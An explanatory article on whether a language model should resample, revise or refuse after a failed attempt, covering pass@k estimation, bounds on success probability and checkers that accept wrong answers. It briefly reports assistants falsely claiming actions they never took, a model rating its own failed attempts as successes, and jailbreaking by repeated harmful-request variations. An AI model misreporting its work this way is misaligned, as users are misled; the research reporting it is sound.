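# After a failed attempt: when a language model should try again, revise or refuse

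## What one failed attempt shows

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. One wrong answer alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model was unlucky or never gets the question right.

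An attempt, or rollout, is one complete response, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. A prompt's success probability, p, is the chance that one fresh attempt at it is correct, with the same model and settings.

Suppose a wedding planner asks a model to seat twelve guests round a table, with conditions on who may sit next to whom, and on average three attempts in ten meet every condition (p = 0.3). A museum visitor asks the same model for the serial number stamped inside a particular clock. Nobody has published that number, so the model can only guess, and p is practically 0. The model answers both people fluently and in the same even tone, and both answers are wrong.

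The seating prompt fails seven times in ten and the clock prompt fails every time, so a single failure hardly distinguishes them. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of prompt equally likely should, after one failure, put the probability of the hopeless kind at about 59 percent. Yet the two prompts call for different next steps. Another attempt at the seating has the same 0.3 chance of success as before, and a handful of attempts will probably include a good one. Another attempt at the clock produces another invented number, so the model should decline. How many failures justify moving from one diagnosis to the other depends on how small a success probability p still makes retrying worthwhile.

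### What p depends on

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) demonstrates the variation with a version of Twenty Questions built for teaching. The player repeatedly asks Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash "Is it relatively small?", with exactly the same conversation before the question each time. The model first answers "Yes" but gives a rare "No" at sample 16.

The definition of p should include the settings because p changes with them. Temperature, for instance, controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens, and *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) treats the chance of solving a question in one attempt as a function of temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, yet the responses often still vary. Horace He's 2025 article for Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard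 Feynman" at temperature zero included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because the number of requests a server processes together changes the order of the arithmetic, and therefore the rounding. When He removed that effect, all 1,000 texts matched. A repeatable answer is no more likely to be correct, but asking again under the same settings is pointless because it produces the same text.

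Published scores don't reveal p, because they average over many prompts and, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out, each prompt has its own. A score of 30 percent could come from a hundred prompts like the seating one, or from thirty that the model always solves and seventy that it never does. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well models turn programming problems into formal specifications. OpenAI's gpt5.3-codex went through its 581 problems three times and solved between 56 and 58 percent on each run. Yet it solved 439 problems at least once and only 202 every time. A reader who saw only a failed run on one of the 237 problems it solved inconsistently would have been wrong to conclude that the model lacked the ability.

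A prompt is beyond capability when p is so low that nobody should expect a correct answer within a stated sampling budget, which is the number of attempts, or the amount of computing, allowed for that prompt. Researchers draw this line in very different places. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks and treated a task as within reach if even one attempt passed. The small model Qwen3.5-9B solved one task once in 32 attempts and another not at all, while the stronger GLM-5.2 solved them 29 and 26 times, so the verdict also depends on the model. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count a question as solvable only if more than half of the sampled answers are correct. The wedding seating is unsolvable by that rule but almost certainly solvable by the 32-attempt rule. The stricter rule suits a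 user who will see one answer and act on it, while the looser one suits a user who can make many attempts and recognize a correct answer.

### Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning

The model lacks a fact in the clock example, whereas in the seating example the prompt supplies every fact but the model combines them badly. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes this distinction between retrieval and reasoning based on how much intermediate work an answer needs, such as calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. It treats the two as tendencies along a continuum because most tasks need both.

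A single model can make errors of both knowledge and reasoning. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) includes a manual classification of 100 wrong answers from Google's Gemini-3-Flash. In 42 of them, the model omitted or misstated necessary facts. In 38, it identified the relevant knowledge but misapplied it, for example by miscounting or filtering wrongly. In 17, it overlooked the knowledge it needed and followed surface cues in the answer options. The other three were formatting errors. Supplying facts is therefore not always enough, and *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found models that still went wrong after working every necessary fact into their reasoning.

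Guan and colleagues object that earlier work on teaching models to admit ignorance dealt mostly with facts and largely overlooked the limits of reasoning. They use Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target and requires little outside knowledge. In their example, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. After several tries, it wrote an expression equal to 0.6 but gave its value as 0.3.

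The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating p. A document containing the serial number would make the clock prompt easy, but no document would solve the seating puzzle. But a model may get a half-remembered date right one time in five, and a puzzle may be too long for any attempt to finish, so knowing that a failure involved reasoning does not show that another sample will help.

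### Sampling again, revising and refusing

In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) ask how to use the next unit of compute after a model fails. The usual options are to sample again, revise or refuse. They distinguish failures due to unlucky sampling, where more attempts help, from structural failures that persist at any compute budget.

Resampling means starting again from the original prompt without showing the model its earlier attempt. It requires a whole new attempt and another check of the result. The model receives no new information and draws from the same probabilities, so p doesn't change. But each result helps the person running the model estimate p.

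Revision shows the model its earlier answer and asks for a better one. The model has to process the old text as well as the prompt, and often writes a criticism before the new version, so a revision can take more computation than a fresh attempt. In return, the model can keep the parts that were right. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that ordinary repair preserves a mostly correct derivation and fixes a fault in one place, but that when there is nothing correct to preserve, the repair is a new attempt at the whole problem. Revision therefore suits a seating plan with one guest in the wrong chair, but not a serial number invented from the first digit onward.

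How much information a revision adds depends on where the criticism comes from. In self-refinement, the model criticizes and revises its own answer without outside information. Outside feedback gives it information it did not produce, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a verdict on the answer. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on the rhetoric of self-correction in language models, argues that self-correction is a genuine capability only when it rests on something concrete of this kind. The evidence on self-refinement is mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) found that average accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions fell under all five revision instructions tested. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports gains from a separate critique in most settings, while *Contextual Drag* (2026) warns that a wrong draft can bias the answers that follow it.

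Published comparisons sometimes fail to distinguish revision from resampling. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which studies answers that must follow a fixed data format, every retry included the error message from the previous failure. A retry might have succeeded because of the message or simply because the model had another attempt, and the paper acknowledges that its design cannot separate the two. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of applied mathematics problems, uses the label "Pass@32" both for getting at least one correct answer in 32 independent samples and for a repair system's success within 32 successive turns, which build on earlier attempts.

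Refusing usually takes the least computation of these responses. In one of the models that Guan and colleagues examined, answers to questions beyond its ability used two or three times as many tokens as proper refusals. The main drawback of refusing is that it gives up the chance of success, which is 0.3 per attempt for the seating and zero for the clock. A refusal adds no information about the problem, but unlike the invented serial number, it lets the user know to look elsewhere. Common scoring methods ignore that benefit. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI has pointed out that most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that expresses uncertainty.

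Refusal can also mean declining a request because answering it could do harm. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, includes both kinds under abstention, which it defines as the refusal to answer a query. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts to separate the two. A model should refuse to give a fictional person's phone number because there is no number to give, and a real private individual's because the answer would invade that person's privacy. The two replies can be worded almost identically, and Son and colleagues found that the processes inside the models overlap but remain distinguishable. For a harmful request, p is irrelevant, since a correct answer may be what does the harm. Here, refusal after a failed attempt means declining because the model cannot produce a reliable answer.

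### When nobody knows that the answer is wrong

Somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can choose how to respond to it. Often a checker notices it. A checker, or verifier, is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. It may be a program, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), another language model or a person. The Lean software that checks the proofs in CAM-Bench is a strict example. The wedding planner can also check a seating against the list of conditions, and can keep asking until one passes. The museum visitor would have to open the clock to check an answer.

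Without that check, the visitor has an unsupported answer, meaning one the model states as established although neither its evidence nor its reasoning establishes it. *AgentRx* (2026) classifies the failures of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. It has a similar category for information with no basis in any input, context or tool output. An unsupported answer can still be correct. If the model guesses a date and happens to be right, the user has no better reason to believe it than if the guess were wrong.

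Asking the model whether it succeeded may not reveal the failure. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B judge its own 32 attempts at the task it solved only once, and it scored 31 as successes. Before starting the task it never solved, it had estimated an 88 percent chance of success.

Failures can also go unnoticed in everyday requests. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studied assistants that were asked to do things like set a reminder but lacked the tools to do them. Across four openly available models, 37.2 percent of responses promised something the assistant could not deliver, and a further 8.7 percent claimed an action that had never happened, such as "Done! I've set a reminder". For these requests p is zero until somebody connects the missing tool, so trying again is useless and the honest reply is a refusal. But a user who receives a false assurance instead has no reason to doubt it, and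 may find out only when the reminder fails to arrive.

If a checker reports the failure, the next step applies to an answer that is probably wrong. Without that information, any rule has to apply to every answer, including the correct ones. If the wedding planner couldn't check the seatings and always asked for a revision, the planner would send back the three correct seatings in every ten along with the seven bad ones.

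## How many failed samples show that a prompt is out of reach

The wedding planner can check every seating against the list of conditions, so each bad seating is evidence about p. Ten bad seatings in a row are stronger evidence than one, but they don't prove that the model can never produce a good one. If the checker makes no mistakes and the attempts are independent (the result of one doesn't affect the others), a short calculation shows how much the ten failures establish.

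### The chance of at least one success

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is therefore 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. Researchers call the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k, and it is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the seating prompt, with p = 0.3, five attempts include a good seating 83 percent of the time and ten attempts 97 percent of the time. For the clock prompt, pass@k is zero for every k. Prompts in between can look out of reach after only a few attempts. If p = 0.1, eight attempts all fail 43 percent of the time, so anyone who stops after eight failures will give up on nearly half of such prompts.

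Pass rates within a single set of problems can cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, prints three problems on which one sample passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts at the 0.17 problem have about a 16 percent chance of all failing. For the 0.005 problem, that chance is about 61 percent even after 100 attempts.

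In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. The simplest way is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but Chen and colleagues warn that the result can vary a lot from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of models on 48 unpublished math problems by a research organization that tracks AI progress, includes a small example. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight altogether, so it solved only four of them both times. (One run used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch's own software, which may account for part of the difference.)

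Chen and colleagues show that using the share of correct samples as p in the formula gives a biased estimate. Suppose p = 0.5 and we draw two samples. The true pass@2 is 0.75. The share of correct samples will be 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the formula turns these shares into estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1. Weighted by probability, the estimates average 0.625, which is too low.

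Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then work out what share of all the possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures. With two samples and k = 2, the estimate is 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.75. If three of the planner's ten seatings are good, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no good seating, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92 percent. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for each of 164 programming problems and averaged the estimates over the problems. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample and 70.2 percent with 100.

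According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), this estimator requires n independent samples for the same prompt, with n reasonably large relative to k. The paper criticizes evaluations that use the number of test cases for a single program as n, since one program is one attempt regardless of the number of tests. Similarly, a hundred identical responses at temperature zero count as one attempt, and a series of revisions doesn't qualify because each revision depends on the one before.

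The sampling settings must also stay the same. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied. The higher temperature lowered the average p but must have raised p on some problems, or pass@100 would have fallen too. So a long run of failures at a low temperature is weak evidence that the same prompt will fail at a higher one.

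### What a run of failures rules out

If every attempt fails, the estimated pass@k is zero, which leaves open how large p might still be. A more useful figure is the largest p that would produce such a run at least one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound after n failures:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 26 percent after ten failures, 9 percent after 32 and 3 percent after 100. Ten failures are therefore still compatible with a prompt that the model gets right one time in four. For more than a handful of failures, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of failures, so it never reaches zero, and it takes about 300 failures to get it below 1 percent and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1 percent.

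The bound means that if p were higher, a run this bad would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that p has a 95 percent chance of lying below the bound. Estimating how likely it is that a prompt is impossible requires an assumption about how common impossible prompts are.

Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 20 are impossible and the other 80 each have a 30 percent chance of being solved on any attempt (p = 0.3). The first attempt fails on all 20 impossible prompts and on about 56 of the solvable ones, so a prompt that has failed once has a 26 percent chance of being impossible (20 out of 76). After five failures, about 13 of the solvable prompts are still unsolved, and the chance that a remaining prompt is impossible is 60 percent. After ten, only two or three solvable prompts are left, and that chance is 90 percent. The chance that the next attempt succeeds drops from 24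 percent before the first attempt to 12 percent after five failures and 3 percent after ten. Each prompt's p stays the same throughout, and only the estimate of it changes. Whether a 3 percent chance justifies another attempt depends on the resources it would use and the value of a correct answer.

These probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that solvable prompts are fairly easy. If the solvable 80 percent of prompts had p = 0.05 instead, the chance that a prompt was impossible after ten failures would be only 29 percent.

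| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on p | Chance the prompt is impossible, if solvable prompts have p = 0.3 | The same, if solvable prompts have p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 26% | 21% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 24% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 29% |
| 32 | 9% | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The example also assumes a gap between solvable and impossible prompts that real sets of prompts may not have. A prompt with p of one in a million is solvable in principle, but a hundred attempts at it would almost certainly all fail, just as they would for the clock. A claim that a prompt is "beyond capability" therefore has to state how many attempts are allowed.

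### The same problems under two budgets

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and more than 600 are still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their significance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so software can check the result and a lucky guess earns no credit.

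In the scored benchmark run, each of five models made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the software around it. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. The scored run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

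| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The official score consists of problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time. A reader who saw only that run would have wrongly concluded that the other three were out of reach. Problem 1 came particularly close to being counted. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), explains that Astra disproved it during the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending at an older model's rates and let it spend almost twice the intended amount. Once they knew the real prices, Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded the solution because it had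 cost $405.

A budget therefore covers the size of each attempt as well as the number of attempts. More attempts of the same size raise pass@k without changing p, while a larger attempt changes p because the model has longer to work. Every recorded success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so these figures don't show whether repeated attempts at $300 would ever have solved them. The counts in the table also can't go straight into the pass@k formula, because the attempts differed in budget and setup.

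Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, Epoch AI ran 56 to completion between two and five times each, for 172 failed attempts in total. For any one problem, the upper bound on p is 78 percent after two failures and 45 percent after five. Pooling all 172 failures would lower the bound to 1.7 percent, but that assumes the 56 different problems all have the same p. Most of them are probably very hard for Astra, but a few could easily be like problem 548, which it solved once in three attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions, and they would like someone to measure systematically how the number of solutions grows with the size and number of attempts.

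Other solutions followed within two months. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions by people as well as machines, included solutions to 17 of the 68 problems. Many of these came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. For 12 of the 17, every attempt that Epoch AI reported in September had failed. A judgment that a problem is out of reach therefore applies only to the model, method and budget used.

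### Why success over many prompts keeps rising

The Erdős attempts are too few to trace a curve of success against the number of samples. Earlier work did so with much weaker models. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02 percent coverage with one sample to 7.1 percent with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which is smaller still, went from 0.27 to 57 percent on a set of math problems. For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could describe the rise with the curve

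coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are constants that they fitted to each case. The logarithm of coverage then follows a power law, meaning that it changes in proportion to a fixed power of k.

This slow, steady rise is surprising because the formula for a single prompt predicts a much faster one. Each further attempt at the seating multiplies the chance of having no good seating by 0.7, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data on 128 math problems and found the exponential pattern on each problem and the power law only in the average across problems.

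They attribute this to the problems having very different values of p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of prompts, the average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), which is 9 percent for ten attempts and 1 percent for a hundred. If every prompt had p = 0.3, it would be 3 percent for ten attempts and practically zero for a hundred. In the mixed set, the easy prompts are solved early, and those still unsolved after k attempts mostly have p below about 1/k. However large k becomes, some prompts need about that many attempts to solve.

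Schaeffer and colleagues also prove how many hard prompts this takes. When k is large, the negative logarithm of the average pass@k nearly equals the average failure rate. Both fall in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The even spread is the case b = 1. When b is smaller, more prompts are crowded near zero and coverage rises more slowly.

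The power law breaks down when a set doesn't contain many very hard prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found this with jailbreaking, in which somebody repeatedly sends variations of a harmful request until the model complies. Meta's Llama 3 8B complied with every prompt within the budget, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate, and it rose faster than a power law. At the other extreme, none of the Pythia models solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia training data contained too little code. Even there, the upper bound on p for each problem is 0.03 percent rather than zero.

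A rising curve is little evidence about any particular unsolved prompt. n samples are too few to measure a p between 0 and 1/n, so Schaeffer and colleagues count the prompts in that range and fit a distribution to the whole set. In tests on simulated data, their method predicted the exponent of the power law with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the usual computation. It forecasts how many more prompts will be solved, but not which ones. If a fifth of the prompts had p = 0, coverage would eventually level off at 80 percent, but that limit would not be visible while the curve was still climbing well below it.

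Sometimes every sample fails because the reference answer is wrong. Llama-3-70B solved 127 of 128 grade-school math problems at least once in 10,000 samples each. The remaining problem had an incorrect reference answer.

### Whether success at large k counts as ability

Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem. Pass@k must therefore stop measuring ability once k is large enough, and in 2025 researchers disagreed about how large that is.

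The dispute concerned reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems at k = 128 before training than after it. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

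The formula shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a model has p = 0.2 on each of two problems, and training raises one to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0. The average score on a single attempt rises from 20 to 45 percent. But with 20 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves 99 percent on average and the trained one only 50 percent. Yue and colleagues saw a similar shift in scores on individual problems. After training, more problems scored near 100 percent, fewer had low scores, and more scored exactly zero. A score of zero in a finite sample doesn't prove that p = 0, since the upper bound on p after 128 failures is still 2.3 percent.

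The main objection to reading so much into large k is that a model can get the right answer by lucky guessing. A model that picks at random on a four-option question has p = 0.25 and will be right at least once in ten attempts 94 percent of the time. When there are more possible answers, a lucky guess only takes more attempts. Yue and colleagues used problems from the AIME, an American high-school math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess is right one time in a thousand, but 1,024 random guesses, the largest k that they mention, include the right answer 64 percent of the time.

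To guard against lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests and read the reasoning behind rare correct answers by hand. Of the 25 grade-school math problems they checked that the original model got right less than 5 percent of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, after they set aside one unclear case. Brown and colleagues had earlier graded 105 of Llama-3-8B's derivations on grade-school problems and found that over 90 percent were sound.

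*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the conclusion with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer and the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are both correct. It compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after training, using five math benchmarks and a smaller model that judges each derivation several times. Manual inspection showed that the untrained model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its ordinary pass@k. The trained model scored well even when a derivation counted as correct only if every judgment of it was favorable.

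The hand checks cover only a few dozen problems, most easy by current standards, and the stricter measure relies on a small model to check the mathematics. Programming provides better evidence than either, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, so guessing cannot fully explain it. But a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is useful only to someone who can make that many attempts and identify the correct one. Yue and colleagues accept this, and say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning rather than to judge its practical value.

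### Where studies draw the line

The table shows how often each of four rules would label a prompt out of reach. The first two are the majority rule of Guan and colleagues, applied here to ten attempts, and the 32-attempt rule of Suvarna and colleagues. The third is one a developer might use, giving up after ten failures. Under the fourth, from Yue and colleagues, a prompt is within reach if at least one of up to 1,024 attempts succeeds.

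| Rule for "out of reach" | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half or fewer of 10 correct | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| None of 10 correct | 3% | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| None of 32 correct | under 0.1% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| None of 1,024 correct | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36% |

The majority rule and the none-of-ten rule give different verdicts on almost every prompt with p = 0.3, although both use ten attempts. Under either rule, chance affects the verdict most when p is near the rule's cutoff. Under the none-of-ten rule, two researchers who each test the same prompt with p = 0.1 will reach opposite verdicts 45 percent of the time. A developer who trains a model to refuse every prompt on which ten attempts failed will teach it to refuse about a third of the prompts with p = 0.1. Yet a user who could make ten attempts at such a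 prompt and check them would get a correct answer 65 percent of the time.

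## Why a correct-looking retry may still be wrong

A correct answer among ten samples helps a user only if the user can pick it out. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculates the chance of submitting a correct answer by multiplying the chance that the samples include one by the chance of selecting it if they do. The first of these is called coverage. On 128 competition math problems, coverage for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98 percent, but choosing its most common answer gets only about 43 percent of the problems right.

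An exact checker makes selection easy. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the first proof it accepts is valid no matter how many attempts failed before it, provided someone has translated the problem into Lean correctly. A checker may reject correct answers, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, consider this less of a problem because the model can try again. It matters more when there is only one attempt. Iyengar found that using a language model to screen single attempts at software repairs lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent because it rejected correct repairs.

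Most questions have no exact checker, and each of the usual substitutes can select a wrong answer. These substitutes are tests that cover only some cases, a language model acting as judge, a reward model, and a majority vote among the samples.

### How many accepted answers are wrong

Suppose a program checks the wedding seatings but wrongly accepts one in twenty bad ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model produces about 300 good seatings and 700 bad ones. The program accepts all 300 good seatings and 35 bad ones, so about 10 percent of the seatings it accepts are bad.

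To generalize, let a be the chance that an attempt is correct. This is p under another name, except that some studies also require valid reasoning. Let e be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong attempt. A fraction a of all attempts is correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − a)e is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

false-pass share = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

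The formula assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer. If it rejects some of them, the false-pass share is higher.

| Chance that an attempt is correct (a) | False-pass share if e = 0.05 | False-pass share if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 71% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The same checker can be reliable on easy prompts and nearly useless on hard ones. When a = 0.02, a checker must accept no more than about one in 930 wrong answers to keep the false-pass share at 5 percent. For the museum clock, where a is practically zero, any serial number a checker accepts is almost certainly wrong.

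If a is known, a seating accepted on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be good as one accepted on the first. But usually nobody knows a, and a run of rejections is evidence that it is low. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 prompts are impossible and the other 80 have p = 0.3. With a checker that has e = 0.05, 14 percent of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 61 percent of those accepted on the eleventh. With no limit on attempts, the checker eventually accepts an answer to every prompt, including the impossible ones, and about 28 of the 100 accepted answers are wrong.

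Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mining or Synthesis?* that this pattern holds more generally. They start by treating all values of a as equally likely, then consider a prompt on which only the Nth attempt passes. A larger N is stronger evidence that a is low, and the false-pass share is larger when a is lower, so the expected share rises with every additional attempt needed.

Rao and colleagues also give a rougher estimate by setting the pass rate to 1/N and solving for a. With e = 0.05, the estimated false-pass share is 5 percent when N = 2, 16 percent when N = 4 and 37 percent when N = 8. From N = 20 onward it is 100 percent, because the checker's mistakes alone would produce one pass in twenty. They acknowledge that both versions simplify by assuming e is the same for every prompt.

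### What mathematicians found in accepted answers

To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, write up to eight answers to each of a set of math problems. A program accepted an answer if its final result matched the reference. They then sorted the problems into groups:

- **Two attempts:** one of the first two answers passed and the other failed.
- **Three to four attempts:** the first two failed, and at least one of the next two passed.
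- **Five to eight attempts:** the first four failed, and at least one of the next four passed.

Three mathematicians with PhDs re-examined 100 randomly chosen accepted answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models judged separate random samples of 1,000 accepted answers per group.

| Attempts needed | False passes according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
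|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28 and 35 percent could be chance, but the rise from 28 to 49 percent is too large to be chance. The rates from both model judges also rose, but they were far too low, at roughly half the human rate for DeepSeek's model and about a quarter for Qwen's. Only one person examined each answer, so the study doesn't show how often the mathematicians would have disagreed.

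An answer with a matching final result could still fail for a serious mathematical error or an unjustified jump in the reasoning, under criteria that Rao and colleagues print as instructions for the model judges. In one of their examples, a Llama model works out a value of 2.42, produces strings of unrelated words and then gives the accepted answer, 2.414. Since the program had already compared the results with the references, many of the false passes probably had the right number and a bad derivation. The human rates therefore don't measure how often final answers were wrong. They matter most to anyone who wants to rely on the derivation or train a model on it. Rao and colleagues are concerned with training, and propose correcting failed attempts instead of searching for rare passes.

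The share of false passes also rises more slowly than it would if e were constant. By the rough estimate, a 28 percent share at two attempts implies an e of about 0.22. At that value, every answer first accepted on the fifth attempt or later should be false, but the mathematicians rejected only about half of them. The checker's error rate evidently varies between problems, so the formula shows the direction of the effect better than it predicts its size.

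### The limit on resampling

Stroebl and colleagues studied the same problem in programming, where a false pass is usually a program with a bug that the tests miss. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer, but the program passed because the original tests contained only integers.

"Inference Scaling fLaws" used the original tests for two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, then ran much larger sets of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Resampling until a program passes can't filter out wrong programs that also pass the original tests, so even with unlimited attempts, accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted programs that are correct. That share was lower for weaker models. For some, it was below the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a single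 attempt, so no number of samples would let them catch up.

Despite this ceiling, trying again after a rejection can only help if a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer. Stopping early can make sense when a false pass does harm, for example because somebody installs the faulty program. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and none if no program passed, and subtracted up to eight points for a false pass. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

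Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the limit is so low. In it, 58 percent of the tasks are easy, with a = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a = 0.13. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs (e = 0.25). By the false-pass formula, 4 percent of the accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63 percent on hard ones. Most of the easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks. If the harm from a false pass is more than about five times the benefit of a correct program, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

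The low limit did not apply to every model. For the Code Llama and Command models, the false-pass rate rose more slowly and the best number of attempts was often much higher, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The result also depends on the larger test sets being correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 programs that had passed a weak set of tests but failed a fuller one. As the audit rules were repeatedly revised, the share of programs confirmed as wrong fell from 69 to 48 percent, because some of the extra tests rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. Stroebl and colleagues had removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, but this would not catch a test that wrongly rejects only some programs.

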